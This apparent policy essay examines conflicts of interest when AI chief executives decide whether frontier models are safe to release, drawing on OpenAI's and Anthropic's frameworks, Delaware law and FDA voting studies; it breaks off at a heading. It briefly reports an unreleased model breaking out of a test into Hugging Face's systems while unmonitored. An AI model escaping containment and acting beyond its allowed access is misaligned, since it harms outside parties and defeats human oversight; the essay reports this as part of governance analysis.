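# Remedies for conflicts of interest when AI chief executives make safety decisions

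## Who decides whether a frontier AI model is safe enough, and what the decider stands to gain

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of them publish a safety framework, the company's own rules on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. A typical rule covers a model that could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, or one that can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. For each model, someone has to decide whether it has reached the dangerous level and whether its safeguards are good enough to continue training it or to release it. This is a threshold decision, and at Anthropic and OpenAI the chief executive makes it, alone or with one colleague.

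Chief executives usually own shares in their companies or profit in some other way when the company's value rises. Releasing a model may raise that value and a long delay may lower it, so a chief executive who decides whether the model is safe enough can gain or lose money from the decision. Banks, hospitals, aircraft makers and the boards of ordinary companies have faced similar conflicts of interest, and most of the remedies people now propose for AI companies come from them.

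### From test results to release

The most detailed account of the steps is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025.

OpenAI staff begin with automated tests, which the company calls scalable evaluations. The tests measure stand-ins for the real danger, such as how well the model troubleshoots the laboratory work involved in making a biological agent. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what a determined attacker could get it to do. OpenAI sets in advance the score at which a model may have crossed a threshold. It treats any score as a lower bound, since better tools may later get stronger results from the same model.

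The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal OpenAI panel. The panel can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for evidence that takes longer and costs more to gather, such as attacks by human experts or laboratory studies. It does not decide on scores alone. OpenAI describes the finding as a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which gives the panel considerable discretion in close cases.

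If the model is over the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the safeguard that blocks each one, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The panel then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes others. Safeguards must be in place before release for a model at OpenAI's High level, and during development for a model at the next level, Critical.

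The chief executive, or someone they designate, then makes the decision, and that power includes "accepting any residual risks". The chief executive also appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the panel (OpenAI states that the panel cannot "filibuster"). The board can reverse a decision, and its Safety and Security Committee can review one.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows that a decision process ending with the chief executive can hold a model back. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that in August OpenAI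 found that Astra might be at the Critical level for cyberattacks, paused work on it, and put its largest training run on hold. The article also reports that OpenAI made a new monitoring system compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold, and described the stronger safeguards it would use when releasing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

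Parts of OpenAI's decision process are changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). On 18 August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, and added that it was still working on a framework to codify this. Its November post describes determinations that "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 Preparedness Framework, where the group reviews every covered deployment. One word in a blog post is weak evidence of a change, though, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian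 and European law, refers readers back to the 2025 text on who decides about deployment.

### The chain at Anthropic and elsewhere

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months on all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. After colleagues criticise the draft, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on the risk assessment and on any plans to deploy or develop that follow from it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board, hear about the decision afterwards. If a much more capable model comes out between reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis of its risks, but the policy does not call for a board vote.

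The one exception is that the board and the trust must both approve the report when a "marginal risk" argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Such an argument holds that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, describes the trigger as a decision "partly based" on such an argument. The July text is narrower. It requires Anthropic to explain itself if the argument plays a partial role, and requires a vote only if the role is major. It does not name who judges whether the role is partial or major, so that judgment presumably falls first to the two people whose decision the vote would check.

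| Step | Anthropic (policy of July 2026) | OpenAI (framework of April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Own experts; outside parties "as appropriate" | Own staff; outside evaluators where OpenAI thinks a model warrants it |
| Recommends | No standing panel; colleagues comment on the draft | Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive appoints |
| Decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a designee |
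| Can overrule | Board and trust must approve, but only where a marginal-risk argument plays a major role | Board can reverse any decision |

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks, but their 2025 editions were less specific about who decides. Google DeepMind left approval of the safety argument to a corporate governance body, Meta left release decisions to a leadership team, and xAI committed to designating owners for particular risks. None of the three gave anyone outside the company the power to stop a release.

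Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of a Risk Report, their organisations and anyone above them in the reporting line may hold no financial interest in Anthropic. Close personal relationships with Anthropic staff also disqualify a reviewer. The policy contains no such rule for the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decisions, while the reviewers only comment.

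### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026 the two had less to decide, at least on paper. Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The promise was never quite absolute, because the May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". But the promise was about the company's own conduct, and outsiders could hold the company to it.

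Version 3.0 replaced it. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its reason is a collective action problem, since the danger depends on what all developers do. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet.

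Anthropic still makes two firm promises to delay, both for models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, until its own precautions match theirs. In both cases, Anthropic judges whether the condition holds.

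The change annoyed people who had taken the old promise at its word. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had explicitly called the policy a commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Anthropic's answer is a clarification, added in April, that it remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks fit (Anthropic, 2026). It has taken a similar step. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic delayed the first training stage of new frontier models by six weeks. The company says the delay was unrelated to any security incident.

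The collective-action argument is serious, and someone with no stake in Anthropic could accept it. One would also expect a company that wanted to keep going to make it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic is moved by the argument itself or by its interest in continuing, and possibly insiders cannot either.

### Conflict of interest

Rules on conflicts of interest exist because of that difficulty. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave the classic account in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), writing about doctors and medical researchers. A professional has a primary interest, which the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study, and secondary interests, such as income. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to have undue influence on judgment about the primary one.

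On this definition, a person can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. Earning income is legitimate, and a doctor who owns a share in a laboratory may order exactly the right tests. Thompson argued that observers usually cannot tell when money has swayed a judgment, so the rules apply to everyone with a conflict, without implying that they did anything wrong. He singled out money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or the wish to be first, not because it is always the worse influence. He also held that a conflict grows more severe with the size of the secondary interest and with the professional's discretion.

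In a threshold decision the primary interest is the safety of the people whom the model could harm. The secondary interest is the decider's stake in the company, and for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, one can put a rough figure on it. According to Financial Express, the prospectus for the company's stock market listing put his holding at 245,259,100 shares at the end of September 2026. At the offer price of $83:

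245,259,100 × $83 ≈ $20.4 billion, and 5% of that ≈ $1.0 billion.

A delay that moves the share price by 5% therefore changes his wealth on paper by about a billion dollars. The true figure is somewhat smaller, because the count includes share options and shares that he only votes on other people's behalf. The price might fall because revenue comes later, or rise because investors had been worried. Either way he has a conflict of interest, because his wealth depends on the decision. The discretion is also wide, and wider than it was before Anthropic dropped its pledge.

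There is a reasonable argument that these conflicts of interest matter little, because an owner with $20 billion in one company has more to lose from a disaster than almost anyone, and he has to live in the world where it happens. Lesser failures already cost money. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general counting the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Customers may well prefer a supplier whose models do not cause such incidents. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI has paused training at what it calls a real competitive cost, without knowing whether other developers keep to comparable standards.

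Large owners have a reason to avoid disaster, but it is weaker than the public's, and it competes with the cost of delay, which comes sooner and is more certain. Suppose a delay would certainly take 5% off the share price, while release carries some chance of a disaster that makes the shares worthless. On money alone, the owner does better to release whenever that chance is below 5%. Hardly anyone outside the company would accept even a one-in-fifty risk of catastrophe to spare shareholders a 5% loss.

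### Directors, officers and their duties

Company law already has rules for decision-makers who have a personal stake in a decision, and the remedies use its terms. Directors sit on the board, which supervises the company and hires and fires its chief executive. Officers, including the chief executive, run the company day to day. One person can be both, like Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. Directors and officers owe the company a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and to put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own.

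That duty is poorly suited to this problem because it protects shareholders from a director who enriches himself at their expense. A chief executive whose shares rise along with everyone else's has the same financial interest as the other shareholders, and the people whose interests may diverge from his are outside the company. Anthropic partly addresses this by being a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of those affected by the company's conduct. OpenAI's for-profit arm has the same form. The directors still decide how much weight to give each interest.

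### Three kinds of remedy

Recusal takes the interested person out of the decision. The chief executive stays away from both the discussion and the vote, and a disinterested person, meaning one with no personal financial stake in the outcome, decides instead. A board can also hand the matter to a special committee of disinterested directors, as boards do when a controlling shareholder wants to buy the company. In OpenAI's decision chain, recusal would remove the chief executive from the last step but leave in place a panel whose members the chief executive chose.

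Another remedy leaves the chief executive in charge of safety decisions but changes what they stand to gain financially. Deferral pays part of an award only years later, when it is clearer how the decisions turned out. Malus cuts an award that the company has not yet paid out, and clawback takes back money that it has. Pay can also depend directly on safety results. These measures keep the decision with the person who knows the company best, but they work only to the extent that pay can be made to reflect the harm.

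The remaining option is to give the decision permanently to someone else. That could be a safety officer inside the company who holds no shares, or a trust or foundation above the company that takes no share of the profits and has legal power over the company to protect its mission. It could also be an outside regulator or independent examiner. Anthropic itself writes that third parties governing all the relevant developers would "likely" be the best way to carry out its recommendations. Whoever takes over must be able to understand the evidence, and for now the companies produce most of it.

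## Recusal and special committees

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware has detailed rules for directors who have a personal stake in a board's decision. The rules grew out of simple cases, such as a board voting on whether to buy a building from one of its directors. The director wants a high price and the company a low one, so someone else has to settle the price.

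### How a conflicted director steps aside

A director with a stake in a deal first tells the other directors about it, then recuses himself. If many directors have a stake, or if the seller is a shareholder who controls the company, the board appoints a special committee. A good committee hires its own lawyers and bankers and can refuse the deal.

A special committee that can only evaluate a deal can fail to protect the company. In 2005 the mining company Southern Peru bought another mining business from its own controlling shareholder, Grupo México. The special committee had authority only to evaluate the offer, and it spent months finding reasons to accept roughly what Grupo México was asking. In 2011 a Delaware judge found that the committee had a "controlled mindset" and that Southern Peru had paid far too much. With interest, the award exceeded $2 billion.

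The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025) rewrote section 144 of the state's corporation law in March 2025. The old section had left the standards of conduct to judges, as Goodwin's *Delaware Creates More Corporate Clarity and Overhauls Rules Governing Conflicted Transactions* (2025) explains, while the new one lists steps that directors and officers can follow to protect themselves from liability. Every member of the board or committee must know the material facts, including any part the interested person played in starting or negotiating the deal. A majority of the disinterested directors must then approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board is interested, the deal must go through a committee of at least two directors whom the board has found to be disinterested. Alternatively, the company can win an informed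 vote of its disinterested stockholders or show that the deal was fair.

Section 144 allows an interested director to take part in the meeting and count towards the quorum, though his presence makes it harder to show that the other directors acted in good faith. A company that skips the section's steps has not necessarily done anything wrong. According to H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), part of an online law casebook, the section is probably best viewed as a safe harbour and not as the only way to approve such a deal.

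Shareholders challenged the amendment under the Delaware constitution, arguing that it took away remedies the state's Court of Chancery had always been able to grant. Nelson Mullins' *Delaware's New Section 144* describes how related lawsuits paused while the Delaware Supreme Court considered the question. The court upheld the amendment in early 2026 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*. In July, Skadden's *New Day, New Rules* (2026) presented the new provisions to companies as current law.

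When a board has followed the required steps, a judge reviews the procedure, not whether the price was right. The same kind of review of a threshold decision could establish that people without a stake had decided whether a model was safe, but not that they had decided correctly.

### Who counts as interested

According to a summary by the law firm Klehr Harrison, a director is interested if he stands on both sides of a deal or gains something from it that shareholders in general do not. Section 144's definition of a material interest likewise excludes any benefit "which would devolve on the corporation or the stockholders generally", such as a rise in the share price. Dario Amodei's 240 million shares therefore do not give him a material interest in releasing a model, because every other shareholder gains in the same proportion. Section 144 probably does not apply to a model release anyway,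 since it covers dealings between a company and its own directors or officers.

A director also fails the test if he has a material family, financial, professional or employment relationship with someone who has a material interest. However, the 2025 amendment made the test easier to pass for directors of listed companies. If the board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, courts must presume that he is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome this presumption, which holds even if the interested person put the director on the board. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, considers factors such as recent employment, family ties and payments from the company, but owning the company's shares does not alone disqualify a director. Haynes Boone, another law firm, cautions that it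 is not yet clear how strictly judges will apply the new definitions.

Judges look harder at directors' independence when the directors decide whether their own company should sue its leaders. A shareholder can bring a lawsuit on the company's behalf, and the board can respond by appointing a special litigation committee of disinterested directors to investigate the claims. If the committee concludes that the lawsuit would harm the company, it asks the court to dismiss the case.

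The Delaware Supreme Court set the test for a special committee's request to dismiss a lawsuit that shareholders have brought on the company's behalf in Zapata v. Maldonado (1981). The company must first prove that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and made a reasonable investigation. The judge may then apply his or her own business judgment to whether the case should end. The court added this second step because directors judging fellow directors may feel a "there but for the grace of God go I" empathy. In a 2003 case over share sales by leaders of the software company Oracle, the judge refused to treat a committee of two Stanford professors as independent because the defendants included another Stanford professor and prominent donors to the university, although neither committee member stood to gain any money.

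The Zapata test comes closer than the rest of Delaware law to what critics of AI companies want, because the judge can examine the committee's conclusion as well as its membership. But the test applies only once somebody has sued, usually after the harm has occurred, and the judge weighs whether the lawsuit is good for the company, so public safety matters only indirectly.

### Shares in a public benefit corporation

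Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, sets out the balancing duty that defines these companies and expressly addresses directors' share ownership. Directors satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and one that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. Under subsection (c), a director's ownership of stock "shall not alone, for the purposes of this section, create a conflict of interest" in a balancing decision. Ownership still creates a conflict if it would do so at an ordinary company, so the question is again whether the director gains something that other shareholders do not.

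The rule is sensible enough for most companies. Founders of public benefit corporations nearly always own stock, and if that alone were a conflict, they could face a lawsuit every time they chose between profit and purpose. The result is odd for AI safety, because a vote on whether a model is safe enough to release is plainly a balancing decision, so a director with $20 billion in Anthropic shares can take part and still count as disinterested. If a director has no conflict, failing to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules that let companies spare their directors from paying damages. A company can choose a stricter rule in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state.

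It is less clear how this applies to a chief executive, because Section 365 covers directors and the chief executive makes a threshold decision as an officer.

Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people a model might harm, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement. At an unlisted company they need 2% of the shares, and 2% of Anthropic's Class A shares before the offering was about 133 million. At a listed company, $2 million worth is enough, or about 24,100 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83. Anthropic's listing therefore made it far easier for a shareholder to sue the company over safety, but it did not help anyone who owns no shares.

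A July 2026 ruling suggests that a public benefit corporation's committee would have a strong legal position if it put safety ahead of the share price. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, approved a conversion of debt into shares that would raise two lenders' combined stake from 25% to nearly 85%. According to Wachtell Lipton, a disinterested special committee with its own legal and financial advisers had considered the alternatives. Shareholders sued because the committee passed over options that they claimed would have been worth more to them. The Court of Chancery held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not seek the best price for shareholders when control changes hands, as directors of ordinary Delaware companies must. Richards Layton's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026) describes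 the ruling as the court's first written decision on the subject. The case concerned a financing rather than a dangerous product, but directors have the same duty in both situations to balance shareholders' interests with those of others.

### A recusal procedure for threshold decisions

Delaware law allows a chief executive to step aside from a safety decision but does not require it, so a company that wants to require recusal has to write its own rule. It could put the rule in its safety framework, though a rule in the certificate of incorporation would be harder to change quietly.

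1. The procedure starts when a model reaches a test score that the company fixed in advance, or when any director or the head of safety testing asks for it. The chief executive has no say in whether it starts.
2. The lead independent director, who heads the directors from outside the management, collects a list of everyone's holdings, including those of relatives, trusts and investment funds. The outside directors rule on who is interested, and nobody votes on his or her own case. The rule has to name share ownership as an interest and set a limit, because Delaware's definition leaves it out.
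3. The chief executive gives the committee a written account and answers its questions in front of the staff who ran the tests. Then he leaves. The staff send their results straight to the committee, without his edits.
4. The committee has three members and a budget for its own technical advisers. Two members make a quorum, and if they disagree, the company does not release the model.
5. The minutes list who attended, what evidence they saw, how each member voted and why. The full board receives them at once, and the public gets a version without the dangerous details.
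6. In an emergency the chief executive can stop training or withdraw a model on his own. Only the committee can let it start again.

The last rule is deliberately asymmetric. In August 2026 OpenAI had to pause work on its Astra model at short notice, and a recusal rule should not delay such a pause. The harder case is an emergency in which safety calls for a quick release, such as the release of a model that can find and repair software flaws attackers are already exploiting. One committee member on call could approve a limited release to named defenders, and the full committee would confirm or reverse it within two days.

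### Anthropic's board, seat by seat

Anthropic's board has seven seats. Financial Express lists the directors' holdings from the prospectus. The table shows the value of those holdings after the offering, at $83 a share, and the paper loss if the price fell 5%. The values are rough because some holdings include options, and they exclude any shares that directors bought in the offering.

| Director | Shares | Value | Loss from a 5% fall |
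|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | 237,259,602 | $19.7 billion | $985 million |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | 238,030,562 | $19.8 billion | $988 million |
| Yasmin Razavi, partner at the investment firm Spark Capital | None in her own name | – | – |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of Novartis | 176,050 | $14.6 million | $731,000 |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | 9,410 | $781,000 | $39,000 |
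| Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft | 9,410 | $781,000 | $39,000 |
| Seventh seat, vacant on 7 October 2026 | – | – | – |

Both Amodeis would have to step aside under any rule that treats shareholdings as a conflict. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The remaining 20% would still be worth almost $4 billion each. The Amodeis are also siblings, so each has a close relationship with another interested person.

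Razavi is a less obvious case. Spark Capital's funds own Anthropic shares, and she is a managing member of the general partners that run several of those funds. The prospectus does not count the shares as hers, and she disclaims beneficial ownership of them. But partners in such funds usually take a share of the profits, and even if she does not, her job is to make the funds' investments profitable, so a serious recusal rule would exclude her too.

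Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elected the remaining three directors. Narasimhan has the largest stake of the three, mostly because a company that he and his wife own bought $9,999,614 of Anthropic preferred shares. Hastings is a billionaire, so his own shares can hardly matter to him. But a donor-advised fund that he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the offering. Donors to these charitable accounts recommend the grants but cannot take the money back, so he would not get richer if those shares rose, although he might well care how much the fund had to give away. Liddell and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million of shares through a trust.

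Who can sit on the committee depends on the company's limit on members' shareholdings. If members may hold no shares, nobody on the board qualifies. A limit of $1 million admits Hastings and Liddell, if Liddell did not buy in the offering, and a limit of $20 million admits all three. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. Adding Hastings, the lead independent director, would give it three members.

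Before the listing, a tied board vote went to the chief executive unless he had a conflict of interest in it, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post that describes the rule as it stood in October. With one seat empty, the six directors could split evenly, and Dario Amodei would then have had the deciding vote. Under section 365(c), his shares did not count as a conflict, but only "for the purposes of this section", so a judge could have read the tie-break rule more strictly. The company could have avoided the doubt by filling the seat or by stating in the rule whether shares counted as a conflict.

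### Altman's outside investments

OpenAI has used recusal for years to deal with a different conflict. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. He did own stakes in many other companies, some of which wanted OpenAI's business. When OpenAI agreed in 2024 to use posts from the forum Reddit, in which he held shares, it disclosed the holding in its announcement and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

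OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested $375 million in the nuclear fusion company Helion and chaired its board. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that he had recused himself from talks about selling Helion's electricity to OpenAI. In 2025 he gave up the chair of Oklo, another nuclear company, which left Oklo freer to negotiate with OpenAI.

Recusal suits contracts like these because the seller's interest is plain and the remaining executives can compare the price with what other suppliers charge. But it covers only part of the conflict. Altman still leads the company that decides how much electricity it will need, and growing demand from AI companies helps energy investors whether or not OpenAI signs with Helion. A chief executive who recuses himself from a threshold decision also keeps influence over it, because he has already set the release date, promised the product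 to customers and decided how many people work on safeguards.

### Problems with recusal from safety decisions

A committee considering a buyout bargains with a buyer, and if it refuses a poor offer, the shareholders keep what they have. A committee deciding whether to release a model has no such counterparty, and no one represents the people the model might harm. Refusing also costs the company money immediately, while the benefit is an accident that does not happen. The committee could ask its technical advisers to make the case against release. Anthropic could choose those advisers under the rule it already applies to outside reviewers of its Risk Reports.

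The conflict also recurs, because the chief executive has a stake in every Risk Report and every release, whereas a director who sells his building has a conflict only once. If the chief executive steps aside every time, the committee in effect permanently takes over part of his job. Its members are part-time directors, such as Narasimhan, who runs one of the world's largest drug companies, so they would need their own staff. The arrangement would soon look more like an independent safety office than a recusal.

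The chief executive's control over what the committee knows is a more serious problem. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", as Fan and Nguyen recount in a law journal article. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, Helen Toner, later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The new board disputed that safety was the reason for the dismissal. According to OpenAI's 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the firm attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. The board then tightened its conflict-of-interest policy, and Altman later left its safety committee. On either account, directors who depend on the chief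 executive for information can be disinterested and still not know enough to decide.

In many companies, nearly everyone may have a financial stake in a safety decision. Courts have long handled this problem with the rule of necessity, which lets a judge with a stake hear a case if no judge without one is available. In United States v. Will (1980), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to decide a case on the pay of federal judges, including its own members. The same rule would let Anthropic's board decide whether to release a model even if every director held shares. But it is a weak justification for a company that chose to pay its directors in shares and can appoint others on different terms. Delaware's usual remedy, a vote of disinterested stockholders, would not help because every stockholder has the same stake in the release.

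Defenders of the present system reply that the chief executive knows the models best and has to answer for the result. The first point is true, but he can share what he knows without voting. Accountability is the better argument. When a committee of three clears a model that goes on to do harm, each member can blame the other two or the advisers, while a chief executive who decided alone has nobody else to blame. He may also be quicker to see that a safeguard is failing. But accountability means something only if someone can remove him, and the directors who removed OpenAI's chief executive could not keep him out. It also comes only after the decision, which his shares may already have influenced.

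## What changes when interested people are removed from a decision

Recusal rules are based on the assumption that a group decides differently once the people with a stake have left. Researchers can test this with votes at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks committees of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective. An official reads out the experts' financial links to drug companies before they vote, so researchers can recount the votes without the members who had links.

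### Drug votes, recounted

Lurie and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, reviewed 221 meetings held by the FDA's drug centre between 2001 and 2004. At 73% of them, at least one committee member or voting consultant declared a link, most often consulting fees or investments. Committee members recused themselves because of a conflict only 22 times, about 1% of the time.

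Lurie and colleagues recounted the votes from 76 meetings at which the experts had voted yes or no on a particular drug, leaving out everyone with a link to the drug's maker or a competitor. Forty-three meetings had at least one such voter. Removing them moved the margin against the drug at 31 of these meetings, typically by three votes, and towards it at eight. The outcome did not change at any meeting, partly because 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous.

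Experts with any financial link to a drug company were about 10% more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. The effect came from those with links to competitors, even though they had a financial reason to vote against it. Lurie and colleagues suggested that experts who take money from any drug company may tend to think well of the industry. The FDA took the same results as a sign that money does not bias votes. Links to the drug's own maker showed no significant effect, but only 11 meetings were usable for that comparison, too few to settle the question.

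Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had campaigned for fuller disclosure. The FDA then paid a contractor to repeat his study on more data, and Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues (2009) got much the same answer in *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings*. They covered 172 meetings up to early 2008, including some on vaccines and medical devices. Linked voters took part in 139 of the meetings, and removing them changed the outcome at seven. Six of those changes created or broke a tie. The seventh reversed a 9–6 vote in May 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a flu vaccine, exceeded its risks in young children.

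At a 2005 meeting on three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors, however, members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had taken fees, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. Lurie and colleagues describe this meeting but did not count it, because it fell outside their study's dates and the FDA had classed it as a general meeting.

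That meeting resembles a threshold decision more than the average drug vote does, because the question was whether a product already earning money was too dangerous to sell, and the experts without conflicts of interest were split. Recusal matters when a vote is close, and a board is most likely to need a committee when a model's test results are ambiguous. The many unanimous FDA votes therefore probably make recusal look less useful than it would be for AI.

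### Links to one company and links to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014), the largest study of FDA votes, analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 experts between 1997 and 2011. It separates experts who had interests only in the drug's maker from those who also had interests in its competitors. Experts with an interest in the maker alone had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with experts who had no links. If unlinked experts split evenly, about 60% of experts with an interest in the maker alone would vote yes. Experts who sat on an advisory board for the maker and no other company had nearly five times the odds, which means about 83% would vote yes on the same assumption.

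Experts with interests in both the maker and its competitors did not vote measurably differently from those with none. A press release from Milbank (2016), the foundation behind the journal, also lists ownership among the ties associated with more votes for the maker, but only when the expert had no ties to its competitors. A founder whose fortune is in a single AI company is likewise an owner with no ties to competitors.

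A small effect on each member can add up in a committee. Suppose three directors must all agree before a model is released, as in the procedure sketched in the last section, and each would independently approve a doubtful model half the time. All three would then approve it one time in eight. If each has a stake that sways him as much as an interest only in the maker swayed the FDA's experts, all three would approve it a little over one time in five. Real directors talk to each other, so their votes are not independent, but their stakes should still make approval more likely.

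These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind. A company is likely to invite doctors who already like its drug onto its advisory board, and they might have voted for it unpaid. The distinction hardly matters for recusal, which removes the person from the decision either way, but it matters a great deal for remedies that change a chief executive's pay. A founder who started an AI company because he believed careful people should build the technology will still believe that after the company cuts his bonus.

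### The experts a committee loses

Excluding people with conflicts of interest can also remove expertise, as happened on the FDA committees that vote on drug approval. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that conflicts as the FDA defines them were associated with slightly more votes for approval, while conflicts under a broader definition were associated with fewer. After a law in effect kept conflicted experts off the committees, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which was not what Congress had intended. Cooper and Golec conclude that expertise shapes votes more than financial links do. One possible explanation is that less expert members find fewer faults in a company's evidence, though the rise in approval votes could also have other causes.

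The FDA still allows exceptions. In a March 2026 report, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes waivers for committee members when the agency's need for their expertise outweighs concern about the conflict. Lurie and colleagues thought the FDA could grant fewer waivers, because seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept the share of participants with conflicts at or below 20%.

Frontier AI has a much smaller pool of disinterested experts. Many people who know how to test a model for dangerous capabilities work for the developers and own their shares. If Anthropic excluded everyone with a stake, its committee might consist of able people from other industries who could not tell a thorough test from a poor one. The committee's technical advisers would have to supply that expertise, and the FDA evidence suggests that choosing them is as important as choosing the members.

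### Bias without a bonus

Unlike the FDA studies, an experiment can separate money from opinion. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports one in which 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five difficult accounting cases. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%, though no auditor stood to gain from either answer. They had also signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias", which should have put them on their guard.

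The second experiment varied the financial incentives. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each, who advised them on the value of a fictional company. The agents then gave the researchers a private estimate and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of professors. This gave them a reason to be accurate, but the sellers' agents still estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

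Some agents had received a fixed fee of $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them afterwards. How they were paid did not significantly affect their private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from their client's success, were biased. But with only about 19 agents on each pay scheme and a few dollars at stake, the experiment could have missed a real effect of pay.

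The agents knew that their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In a third experiment, where every agent received a fixed fee, 57% bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the right answer, and 25% were correct.

This fits the argument in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) that professionals often do not notice how far a conflict has compromised them. A chief executive's sincere statement that his shares play no part in his safety decisions is therefore weak evidence that they don't. The experiments also count against a recusal rule based only on shares. Even if Sam Altman owned no equity in OpenAI, as he told the Senate, he was still its chief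 executive, and these results suggest that the role alone would be enough to bias his judgment.

### Disclosing the conflict and staying in the room

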